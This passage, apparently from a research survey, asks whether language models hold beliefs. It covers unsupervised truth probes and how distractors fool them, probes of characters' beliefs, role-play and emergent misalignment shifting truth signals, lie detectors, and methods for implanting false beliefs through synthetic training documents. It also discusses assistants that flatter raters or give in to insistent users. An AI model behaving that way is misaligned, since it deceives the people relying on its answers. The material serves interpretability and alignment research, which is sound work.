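Both probes are perfectly consistent, but the rater's probe has the lower total because his verdict is more predictable than the effect of sugar. Contrast-consistent search would therefore slightly favor the rater's probe.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a much more general result: for any division of the questions into two groups, there is a probe for which both penalties are zero on every question. This holds even if the groups are chosen by tossing a coin for each question. The probe outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" if the coin landed heads, and the reverse if it landed tails. A low penalty is therefore no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe may be unable to express most of them. Which one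 training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes detected the word "not". They ran the method on simple facts and their negations in LLaMA 30b. The probes achieved very low penalties but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and keeping the better of two labellings guarantees at least 50%. At the last layer, the probes' average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The method subtracts each group's average activation, which should have hidden this difference from the probes but didn't.

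### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds when a text contains something more prominent than the correct answer. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes then learned to separate the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

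A random word is unlikely to appear in real data, so the next experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copied. Farquhar and colleagues followed the review with a sentence giving Alice's verdict, which they had chosen at random, and then a question asking what "you" think. Contrast-consistent search found Alice's verdict, largely regardless of the review. So did two simpler methods, including principal component analysis, which just takes the direction in which the activations vary most. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well, so the activations also contained information about the review itself.

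Alice's opinion also had an effect when the prompt didn't state it. The task was to say what a short text was about, and the worked examples included the explanation that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. They did well on every other topic, where Alice answers correctly, so testing them only on topics such as animals and films would not reveal that they followed Alice's answers rather than the correct ones. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer for texts about companies.

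Farquhar and colleagues leave open two explanations for why a probe matches Alice's opinion in the first Alice experiment. The probe might represent what she believes, or it might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" is the same as the word after "I think it is". A third explanation is that the probe tracks what the "I" who answers the question is about to say. If everyone copies Alice, this speaker presumably does too, so the probe would still match her opinion. All three explanations count against the claim that the method isolates the model's own view, but only the first involves a representation of Alice's beliefs.

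Collin Burns anticipated part of this problem. He suggested that only a few features in a network would behave as consistently as truth does, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be far too many. The beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could pass the same consistency test. They expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a well-simulated person would pass those too. They have not shown this, but it follows quite naturally from the simulator view, on which a network that is better at simulating people will have more in its activations that looks like knowledge.

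### What later work changed

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method. It pointed out that subtracting averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the pairs of texts into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should also remove a distraction like Alice's opinion.

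Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a wider range of methods on newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and no post-training. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from easy labelled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to harder questions. In one test, each school maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. Whether someone agrees with an answer seems to be a particularly prominent feature, which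 is a problem for developers who want to look past the rater's approval.

The methods also often detected something other than what the prompt asked about. Canavan and colleagues used political statements labelled both for accuracy and for which side they favour. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched the political labels more closely than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes into one, and these were not reliable on the other tests. Canavan and colleagues also tried clustering on some of the data, but it didn't change their conclusions.

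Another test checked whether a method gives less extreme scores when there is nothing to know. The data mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. The methods gave the political claims scores about as extreme as those for the maths, although some methods were good at recognising correct solutions.

These results don't show that the networks lack a representation of truth. Llama 3.1 is well behind the best models of 2026, and the task was to find such a representation without labels for the questions of interest, which is harder than checking whether one exists. Easy labelled examples sometimes helped a lot. In the larger model, a probe trained only on number comparisons was fairly good at distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones, but it was much worse in the smaller model.

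Probes trained with labels have also improved. According to a later review by Levinstein and Herrmann, the probes' failures with negation led other researchers to look for truth directions that work for negated and compound sentences too. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along straight lines in the activations. Shifting the activations along such a line while a model judged whether a statement was true changed its judgement. But the best direction for plain statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements about cities. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, but that the probes that detect this transfer poorly from one set of questions to another. So there is good evidence that networks represent something closely related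 to truth, at least for simple factual statements, but it is unclear whether this is one thing or several.

### A belief about the milk and a belief about Noor

A probe might confuse the model's belief with somebody else's, but one can look for both at once. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with short stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one story, Noor works in a coffee shop and fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. They followed the story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labelled whether it is true according to Noor and whether it is true according to an "oracle", a spectator who knows everything that happens.

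They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Probes could read the oracle's answer from many heads. For Noor's answer, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads contained both answers. So when the two labels conflict, a network can represent a fact and a character's mistake about it separately.

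To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction for "true for the character, false for the oracle". Mistral's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. Random shifts of the same kind had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so the shift may mostly have made the model more likely to say that people are mistaken.

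Zhu and colleagues call the oracle's perspective the model's own, and "self" in their title refers to it. But the oracle's label comes entirely from the story. The pitcher contains almond milk because the narrator said so, and there is no further fact about Noor's milk for the model to believe. Anyone who believed the narrator would have the oracle's beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this "self" as an omniscient reader of the test. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even Pythia-70m, which is so small that it knows very little about the world, accurately represents beliefs from this omniscient perspective. This suggests that a model only needs to follow the story to represent them.

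Separating the model's belief from the narrator's requires a narrator who is wrong about the real world. Suppose a story says that the children ate cake and the sugar made them wild, though their aunt, a paediatrician, refused to believe it. The narrator is wrong about sugar, but within the story the sugar did have an effect. If the network also has an estimate of what sugar really does, there are three things to look for in its activations: the aunt's belief, what is true in the story, and what is true in reality. Zhu and colleagues' labels can't distinguish the last two.

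Later studies extend the finding about characters without closing this gap. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that beliefs from other perspectives can also be read from the attention heads of a model that processes video. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) questions whether the two beliefs are stored separately. Its prompts give an object one colour in reality and another in a character's belief, then ask for the real colour, the believed one, or just the colour. The paper argues that both colours use the same slot in the network, and that the question determines which one is routed there. If so, a probe on that slot will show the belief of whoever the prompt is asking about. When the question asks only for the colour, the models tested default to the one the prompt presents as real.

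This default still gives the second reply some support. It belongs to no character, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of the omniscient perspective are fairly stable, whereas those of characters' beliefs change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. But a default narrator whom the network always believes would explain these results just as well. Some behavioural evidence also counts against the title's "self". Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models could act strategically on what they and others know. Recent models matched people at modelling others, but even the best failed to model themselves unless they could first reason in writing. If the oracle's perspective represented the model's own knowledge, one would expect modelling itself to be easier than modelling others.

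### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting a representation as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the answers decoded from the representation should mostly be true on questions the model should know about. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but it is hard to work out which falsehoods would be reasonable for a network trained on much of the internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs explain this better than merely reasonable ones. The test has to use settled questions, just as someone learning a stranger's language wouldn't start by asking about disputed topics such as monetary policy.

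Coherence requires a network that represents a statement as true to represent its negation as false. It also requires two wordings of the same claim to get the same value. A belief about "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should be decodable in the same way as a belief about either half. Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on statements about cities would be useless for statements about sugar. Herrmann and Levinstein count the separate directions for plain and negated statements about cities as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that a network without a single truth representation might still keep track of what is true in a piecemeal way.

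Their last standard, use, requires the network to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief when producing its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards false, and ask again. If the model now recommends holding a newspaper over one's head, it was probably using the representation. The nephew's forecasts fail this standard because, though accurate, they play no part in what his uncle buys.

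Herrmann and Levinstein intend their standards to distinguish beliefs from things that merely resemble them, and they don't discuss an evaluator's opinion as a separate case. The table applies each standard to that case, supposing that the network contains a representation of what the sugar rater would call correct.

| Standard | Would the rater's encoded opinion pass? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, except on questions where the testers know that he is wrong |
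| Coherence | Yes, if his opinions are reasonably consistent |
| Uniformity | Yes, if the network represents his opinions on all subjects in the same way |
| Use | Yes, in an assistant that has learned to give his answers |

An accuracy test can show that a probe tracks the rater's opinion if the test includes the question about sugar and the testers have read the trials. It can't show this with mistakes that the testers share, which are the mistakes they would most like a probe to catch. The human simulator caused the same difficulty for training. It would be even harder to show that a probe tracks an expert's opinion, because nobody yet has correct labels for the questions that experts get wrong.

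Coherence hardly helps distinguish the model's belief from a speaker's, as Alice showed, unless the speaker contradicts himself. Uniformity might rule out one particular person's beliefs, since the network is unlikely to represent his views on the atomic number of scandium. But post-training covers nearly every subject, so a general representation of "what raters mark as correct" could be as uniform as truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that networks represent popular belief and truth separately. It found that a probe for what people of an era believed was nearly at right angles to its truth probe.

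That leaves use, which seems the most promising if tested widely enough. In ordinary chat, an assistant that flatters the rater constantly relies on his opinion, so shifting its representation of that opinion would change its answers. The test should therefore include tasks in which his opinion makes no difference. Researchers could shift the supposed belief about sugar towards "true" and ask the model to predict the results of a new trial, or to continue a paediatrician's review article. A belief about sugar should affect both, whereas a representation of the rater's opinion should affect only what the model predicts he will say and what it tells people to please him. A prompt describing a new trial that the rater hasn't heard of should change the belief but not the representation of his opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that comprehensive tests of use don't exist yet, because nobody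 understands well enough how a network combines its beliefs with everything else.

They also leave open whether a belief has to be stable over a conversation. A parent's insistence alone should barely change a belief about sugar. In *Not One Belief*, researchers trained a truth probe beforehand and left it unchanged, and its reading moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept during a dialogue. The paper also cites an experiment with two cooperating models, in which one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true. The models' beliefs may have changed, or the probes may have been tracking the answer to which the speaker was committed. In the second case, the reading would change when the Assistant gave in to the parent.

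A direction that works the same way across subjects isn't enough evidence against the simulator view. The same direction would also have to mark the claim about sugar as false whether the network is writing lines for the expert, the layman or the Assistant, even when those lines say the claim is true. If the mark changes with the speaker while the evidence stays the same, the probe is detecting the speaker's belief.

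## What happens to internal truth signals when a model plays a role

A model that affirms that the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black tested whether role-play changes only what the model says or also which statements its activations represent as true.

### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

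The paper opens with the example of Aristotle, but its main experiment used ten historical people, among them Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves. He would have rejected the claim that barnacles are plants (an invented example). Both statements are false, so a probe that tracks truth should score both low whoever is speaking. A probe that tracks Darwin's opinions should score the aether statement higher when Darwin is speaking, but not the barnacle statement.

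Sturgeon and colleagues gave characters to two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, in four ways:

- Prompting: a description of Darwin's period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge, placed before the conversation.
- Examples: up to 32 questions and answers about Darwin's life, in the first person but without his name.
- Fine-tuning: further training on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
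- Character training: a longer procedure that starts from a short written account of Darwin's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that fit this account to its own ordinary ones, and then trains on descriptions of itself as Darwin.

For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, the broad worsening in behavior that GPT-4o showed after training on insecure code. They trained Llama on examples that were mostly bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from none.

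The models usually answered in character. When asked for a name, birthplace and occupation, Llama did so 100% of the time after prompting and 98.4% after fine-tuning, but only about half the time after 32 examples. So if the probe's output doesn't change under prompting or fine-tuning, that isn't because the model failed to adopt the Darwin persona.

To compare different models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the probe's raw score s on a common scale:

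calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The calibrated score is scaled so that a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. Suppose raw scores average −3 for false statements and +5 for true ones, and the statement about the aether has a raw score of −1. Its calibrated score is 2/8, or 0.25. If training raises the raw score to 0 and the averages stay the same, the calibrated score becomes 0.375, a "lift" of 0.125. For models whose weights had changed, the researchers trained a new probe on the changed model, because training can change the direction in which a network represents truth.

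They also tested behaviour by putting a false claim into the model's own turn and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Someone testing the sugar theory this way might have the model assert it, then ask what a school should serve before an exam. A model that really accepted the theory would not recommend fruit juice.

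### How far each kind of training went

The table gives the results for false beliefs of the character's era, or, for emergent misalignment, for harmful falsehoods.

| Training | Llama: probe lift | Llama: defended when challenged | Llama: used in later reasoning | Qwen: probe lift | Qwen: defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.04 | 17.3% |
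| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.089 | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.15 | 43% |

In later reasoning, Qwen used the false belief 26.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 53.8% after character training.

Fine-tuning changed little beyond what the model said. When challenged, the fine-tuned Llama readily gave up Darwin's errors, but 64.9% of the time it defended true claims he would have accepted. It often withdrew an error while still speaking as Darwin, so the challenge breaking the role-play doesn't fully explain a low score on this test.

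Character training raised the probe's score for the era's errors and also lowered its score for truths that people of the era rejected. The probe showed no such lowering with prompting or fine-tuning. The character-trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. A model can therefore speak fluently as Darwin with its factual estimates nearly intact or with some of them altered, and its fluency does not show which has happened.

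Emergent misalignment has a stranger effect. Llama's training examples were about medicine, but the largest lifts were for statements denying historical atrocities (+0.29) and statements praising the people responsible for them (+0.27). Ordinary factual statements moved by about 0.01. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. Fine-tuning Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace produced a lift of 0.17, while the same procedure with 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice produced a lift of 0.44. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the model trained on bad medical advice.

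The lifts in the table aren't strictly comparable. The emergent misalignment figure covers only falsehoods about historical evil. The character training figures appear to be differences between statements the character would have believed and statements it would have rejected, while the fine-tuning figures are plain changes in score. The contrast is, if anything, sharper in a fairer comparison from layer 56 of Llama, where the difference between believed and rejected statements grew by 0.201 after character training and shrank by 0.029 after fine-tuning.

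The misaligned models' behaviour is also hard to interpret, because they defended false claims at high rates on every subject, including ordinary facts for which the probe's readings had hardly changed. Llama even defended its harmful falsehoods more often than it defended truths (56% against 35%), which could as easily reflect a tendency to disagree as a belief in the claims.

The probe and the model's behaviour agree better for the fine-tuned characters. The model defended a statement about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. So the probe seems to pick up something that affects which statements the model will defend.

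### A gap that isn't acceptance

One result seems to contradict this. Sturgeon and colleagues report a "protection gap" for Llama of 0.86 under prompting and 0.93 after fine-tuning. If the gap were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, these numbers would mean the model had accepted Darwin's errors almost completely.

The gap compares two changes. Let Δ be the change in a statement's probe score when the model takes on a character. Then

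protection gap = Δ(false statements the character believed) − Δ(false statements the character rejected)

Readings from an earlier layer show how this can be large when the model has accepted nothing. After prompting, the score of the believed statements fell by 0.91 and that of the rejected ones fell by 1.88, so the gap was

−0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97

Both kinds of statement moved towards "false", and so did plainly true statements, whose score fell by 2.38. A score that falls less than the others has held up well by comparison, but it has still moved towards "false".

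These gaps also appear to be in different units, raw probe scores, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. On the calibrated scale, the gap after fine-tuning was about 0.08 for Llama at layer 30 and 0.03 for Qwen. After fine-tuning, Darwin-style errors had a calibrated score of 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character would also have accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the errors' score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model had a role to play. The probe already scored an error like the aether as less false than "Paris is in Spain", perhaps because it sounds more plausible.

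The size of the gap doesn't match the degree of acceptance either. Character training produced a gap of 0.56, smaller than the gap from fine-tuning, even though the training changed the model's beliefs more by every other measure.

The gap was positive for all 15 characters under prompting and fine-tuning, so the character still has some effect on the activations. But in Llama, much of the gap may not depend on the particular character. Thirty-two facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about other historical people 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts 0.33. Any mention of history seems to make old-fashioned errors score slightly higher on the probe. In Qwen, only facts about the right person had this effect.

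### What the probe might be reading

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than belief. They trained the probes on simple true and false statements, whereas the errors of past eras are falsehoods that educated people once found convincing. But their separate probe for what people of an era believed, which is nearly at right angles to the truth probe, distinguished a character's beliefs from matched falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. This suggests that the network does represent what Darwin would endorse, and that the truth probe mostly measures something else.

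The probes' reliability also depends on the layer. They were trained on plain text but applied to chats. In a chat format, the probe at layer 56 of Llama still ranked true statements above false ones, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The layer-30 figures, including the 0.124 for character training, are therefore less trustworthy than those from layer 56.

The researchers also placed each statement in the user's turn, so the model was reading the claim about the aether, not making it. Beckmann and Butlin suspect that a network represents the user while the user is speaking, and that would apply here. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the Assistant's turn made no significant difference, but the model still hadn't generated them itself.

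von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, closed this gap by collecting 8,916 answers that three models had written themselves. Each model answered questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To stop a probe from simply noticing which character the prompt described, they then placed both the true answer and the false one after the character's prompt. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

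In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain factual statements, much like the one in the study of Darwin, scored 0.61. Another, which reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", scored 0.33, so it mostly got true and false backwards. von Klinski and colleagues traced many of the failures to instruction-following. Post-training teaches a model both to be truthful and to follow instructions, and a probe meant to detect one can easily detect the other. They tested this with sums where only the wrong answer had the requested brackets, and nearly every earlier probe scored the wrong answer higher.

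They then trained a probe on the usual simple facts together with questions that the prompt ordered the model to answer falsely, labelling each answer by whether it was correct. This probe scored 0.976 on the characters' answers. It also passed a test in which the prompt gave the speaker a false private belief, such as Nora's belief that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to voice it. So a direction in the activations separates true from false while the model plays someone who is wrong, which is good evidence against the view that the network represents only the current speaker's opinion. However, among the characters' answers, the true ones were in the Assistant's measured voice and the false ones in the voice of a conspiracy theorist or a wizard, which might have helped the probe tell them apart.

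Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something closer to what a simulator theorist would predict. They looked for a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B that would still hold during a game of "opposite day", in which the model gives the opposite of the right answer. Then they fed the model conversations in which it gradually took on a role. In one, it came to talk as though it were conscious. In another, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Basic science facts still registered as true along the truth direction, but for questions about the conversation's own topic, the true and false answers switched positions, so the false answer registered as true. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung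 back and forth.

One of the questions was "Do you experience qualia?", meaning conscious experiences. The answer can reasonably change when a different character is speaking, because "you" then refers to someone else. The answer to "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" doesn't depend on who is speaking, and the study gives some reason to hope that it wouldn't flip, just as the science facts didn't in a chat about consciousness. But if a parent spends an hour insisting that sugar makes children hyperactive, the question is on topic, and on-topic answers were the ones that flipped. A science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect than a conversation, so it may matter whether the model is reading about a character or playing one.

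### A part to play or a reason to believe

A prompt can instruct a model to play someone, or it can give the model information about the world. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers who study deception often confuse the two. Researchers ask a model a question, change the prompt, ask again, and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. But if the new prompt changed the model's belief, the second answer may be honest.

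Smith and colleagues found that when a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say it was Gemini. It dropped the role more easily if the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". When a prompt cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it wrote in stage directions ("I snap to attention") and nearly always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, because if Gemini had only been obeying the prompt, it should have stayed in character in the other cases too. But they infer this from behaviour alone, and Gemini could have been treating the plain statement as a stricter order.

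Their interpretation makes sense under the formal definition of honesty, which treats the prompt as part of what an agent observes. A model has little evidence about what it is, and a developer's prompt is a good source of it. But the prompt "You are Charles Darwin" provides no evidence about the aether. An honest agent should therefore revise its belief about its name much more readily than its beliefs about physics, which is roughly what the two studies found.

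In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims and measured how deeply they believed them. They proposed testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim under pressure, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent known truths. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their own tests from these three. One of the 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believed this should use 450°F for cakes when writing software for a smart oven, and should expect bakeries to spend more on replacing their ovens.

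The researchers implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. One was to use a prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Another was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents (news articles, textbook pages and so on) that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods got the model to use most of the claims in its work, but the results differed when the claims were challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The prompted model largely went back to the truth. The model trained on documents mostly kept the false claim, even when a second model argued against it for four turns. It was less consistent about blatant falsehoods. A model trained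 to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

After a misleading prompt, the parent's question, "What do you yourself think?", can recover a belief that the model had before. After thorough training, the question gets the trained belief, and the model has no hidden belief that a more pointed question would reveal.

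Slocum and colleagues' internal test results seem to disagree with those of the study of Darwin. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, even when only a prompt had implanted them. The likely reason is that their prompts argued for a claim about cakes, while the prompts in the Darwin study told the model whom to play. The layers, statements and probe positions also differed, so this explanation isn't certain. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, still identified most of the false claims. It failed only on some of the most plausible ones, and only when training on documents had implanted them. The sugar theory is much more plausible than an inverse cube law, so it is probably the kind of error that training could implant deeply.

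Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that training can also change how a model treats claims in its prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document following a tag that stated the fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

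To see what was happening inside the model, the researchers translated the activations of its middle layers into words and counted words like "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these appeared often when the tag contained a falsehood. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as for a true fact. By this measure, the trained model showed no sign of rejecting the falsehood, yet it gave way under push-back more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. A model can therefore show internal signs of accepting a claim without defending it very firmly.

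### Something beneath the speaker

The results for prompting and fine-tuning suggest that a network has an estimate of the facts that is separate from the beliefs of the character speaking. Llama can say in Darwin's modest voice that the aether carries light, while its activations represent the claim much as they did before it took on the role. If the network represented only its characters' beliefs, a convincing portrayal of Darwin should have changed those activations to match his physics.

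A simulator theorist can answer that the Assistant was still present in the role-play studies. All the models had been through post-training, and perhaps the Assistant was playing Darwin as an actor would, keeping its own opinions. In Chalmers's terms, the model would be pretending to be Darwin while realising the Assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues define the belief they look for as whatever the Assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. On this account, the signal that survives role-play is the Assistant's opinion, even when the model speaks as Darwin. A base model would be a better test because it has no Assistant. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did find a truth signal of sorts in LLaMA 30b, which had no post-training, so the signal can't come entirely from the Assistant. However, they didn't test whether it survives when the model plays a role.

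The results for deeper training favour the simulator theorist a little more. Schooling changes what people believe, so a belief that changes in training isn't necessarily a character's belief. The more important question is whether the change has anything to do with evidence. Training on bad medical advice moved the denial of atrocities towards "true", though such advice contains no evidence about the Holocaust. This makes more sense as a change in who the default speaker is, as on the persona selection model, with the truth signal partly following that speaker's outlook, than as a revised estimate of history. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly propose that role-play selects a character the network already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's worldview.

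In the parent's case, what a probe shows depends on why the model blames sugar. If the model is playing a part or humouring her, a good probe has a fair chance of showing that the network still represents the claim as false. If training has made the Assistant sincerely believe the claim, the probe may classify it as true. A developer who had kept a copy of the model from before that training could compare the two and see that the probe's estimate had changed, but he would have to read the trials to find out which estimate was right.

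## Consistency across prompts as evidence of a single belief

The third reply to the simulator view is that an answer is the model's own if a single belief explains both that answer and what the model says and does when someone presents the matter differently. Researchers can test this using only the model's responses, without first finding the belief in its activations.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

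The reply depends on interpretivism, which Keeling and Street used to argue that the Assistant has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder take their version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who wrote in 2025 that a system has a belief if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. Wilder explains why the assumption of rationality matters. A kitchen timer is perfectly predictable but doesn't believe anything. And one can make sense of any behaviour by supposing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, someone who always bets against what she says might want to lose money. So the belief has to produce the behaviour by combining in a simple way with ordinary aims.

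Interpretivism doesn't take into account how a network produces its responses, so some people will think it leaves out the most important thing about belief. They can still accept the weaker conclusion that a model that passes the test has what Chalmers calls a quasi-belief.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they think it remains open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They call the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also remark that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions concern the chatbot built on top of it. A consistency test measures the chatbot's behaviour, so even if the results show a belief, a simulator theorist can still attribute it to the Assistant rather than to the language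 model.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model reads a profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two groups scored higher on average.

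Every case turns on one yes-or-no fact, and the 16 prompts all concern that fact. Three of them ask how likely it is, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 ask for decisions on stated terms, in three framings with four versions each:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least t.
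- Bet: accept or decline a bet that gains r points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Costs: decide about screening when missing a sick patient costs r times as much as screening a healthy one.

The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth p · r − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). The break-even point for the costs is also p = 1/(r + 1). So when t = 1/(r + 1), anyone who wants the best average result should make the same decision under all three framings.

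Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind all 16 responses to a case there is one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They assume that the probability a model states varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision a, they assume

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in an area. β must be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only make screening more likely. If β is large, the model switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" as z passes a threshold, and α sets that threshold.

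One of the patients was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose a model says that he has a 15% chance of kidney disease, and take that as z. (The 15% is invented, as are the values of β below.) A bet that gains 9 points breaks even at 10%, so a model that follows its instructions has a threshold of 10%, which means that α = −β · logit(0.10). If β is 2, then α is 4.39, and since logit(0.15) is −1.73,

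logit Pr(accept) = 4.39 + 2 · (−1.73) = 0.93

This corresponds to a probability of 72%. The table repeats the calculation for the other bets and for a more decisive model.

| Gain if he has the disease | Break-even probability | Average gain at 15% | Chance of accepting, β = 2 | Chance of accepting, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 5% | +2.00 | 92% | over 99% |
| 9 points | 10% | +0.50 | 72% | 99% |
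| 4 points | 20% | −0.25 | 33% | 3% |
| 2 points | 33.3% | −0.55 | 11% | under 1% |

An observer can also use the bets a decisive model accepts to predict the probability it would state if asked. If the model accepts the first two bets and declines the others, z is probably between 10% and 20%.

### How much one number predicted

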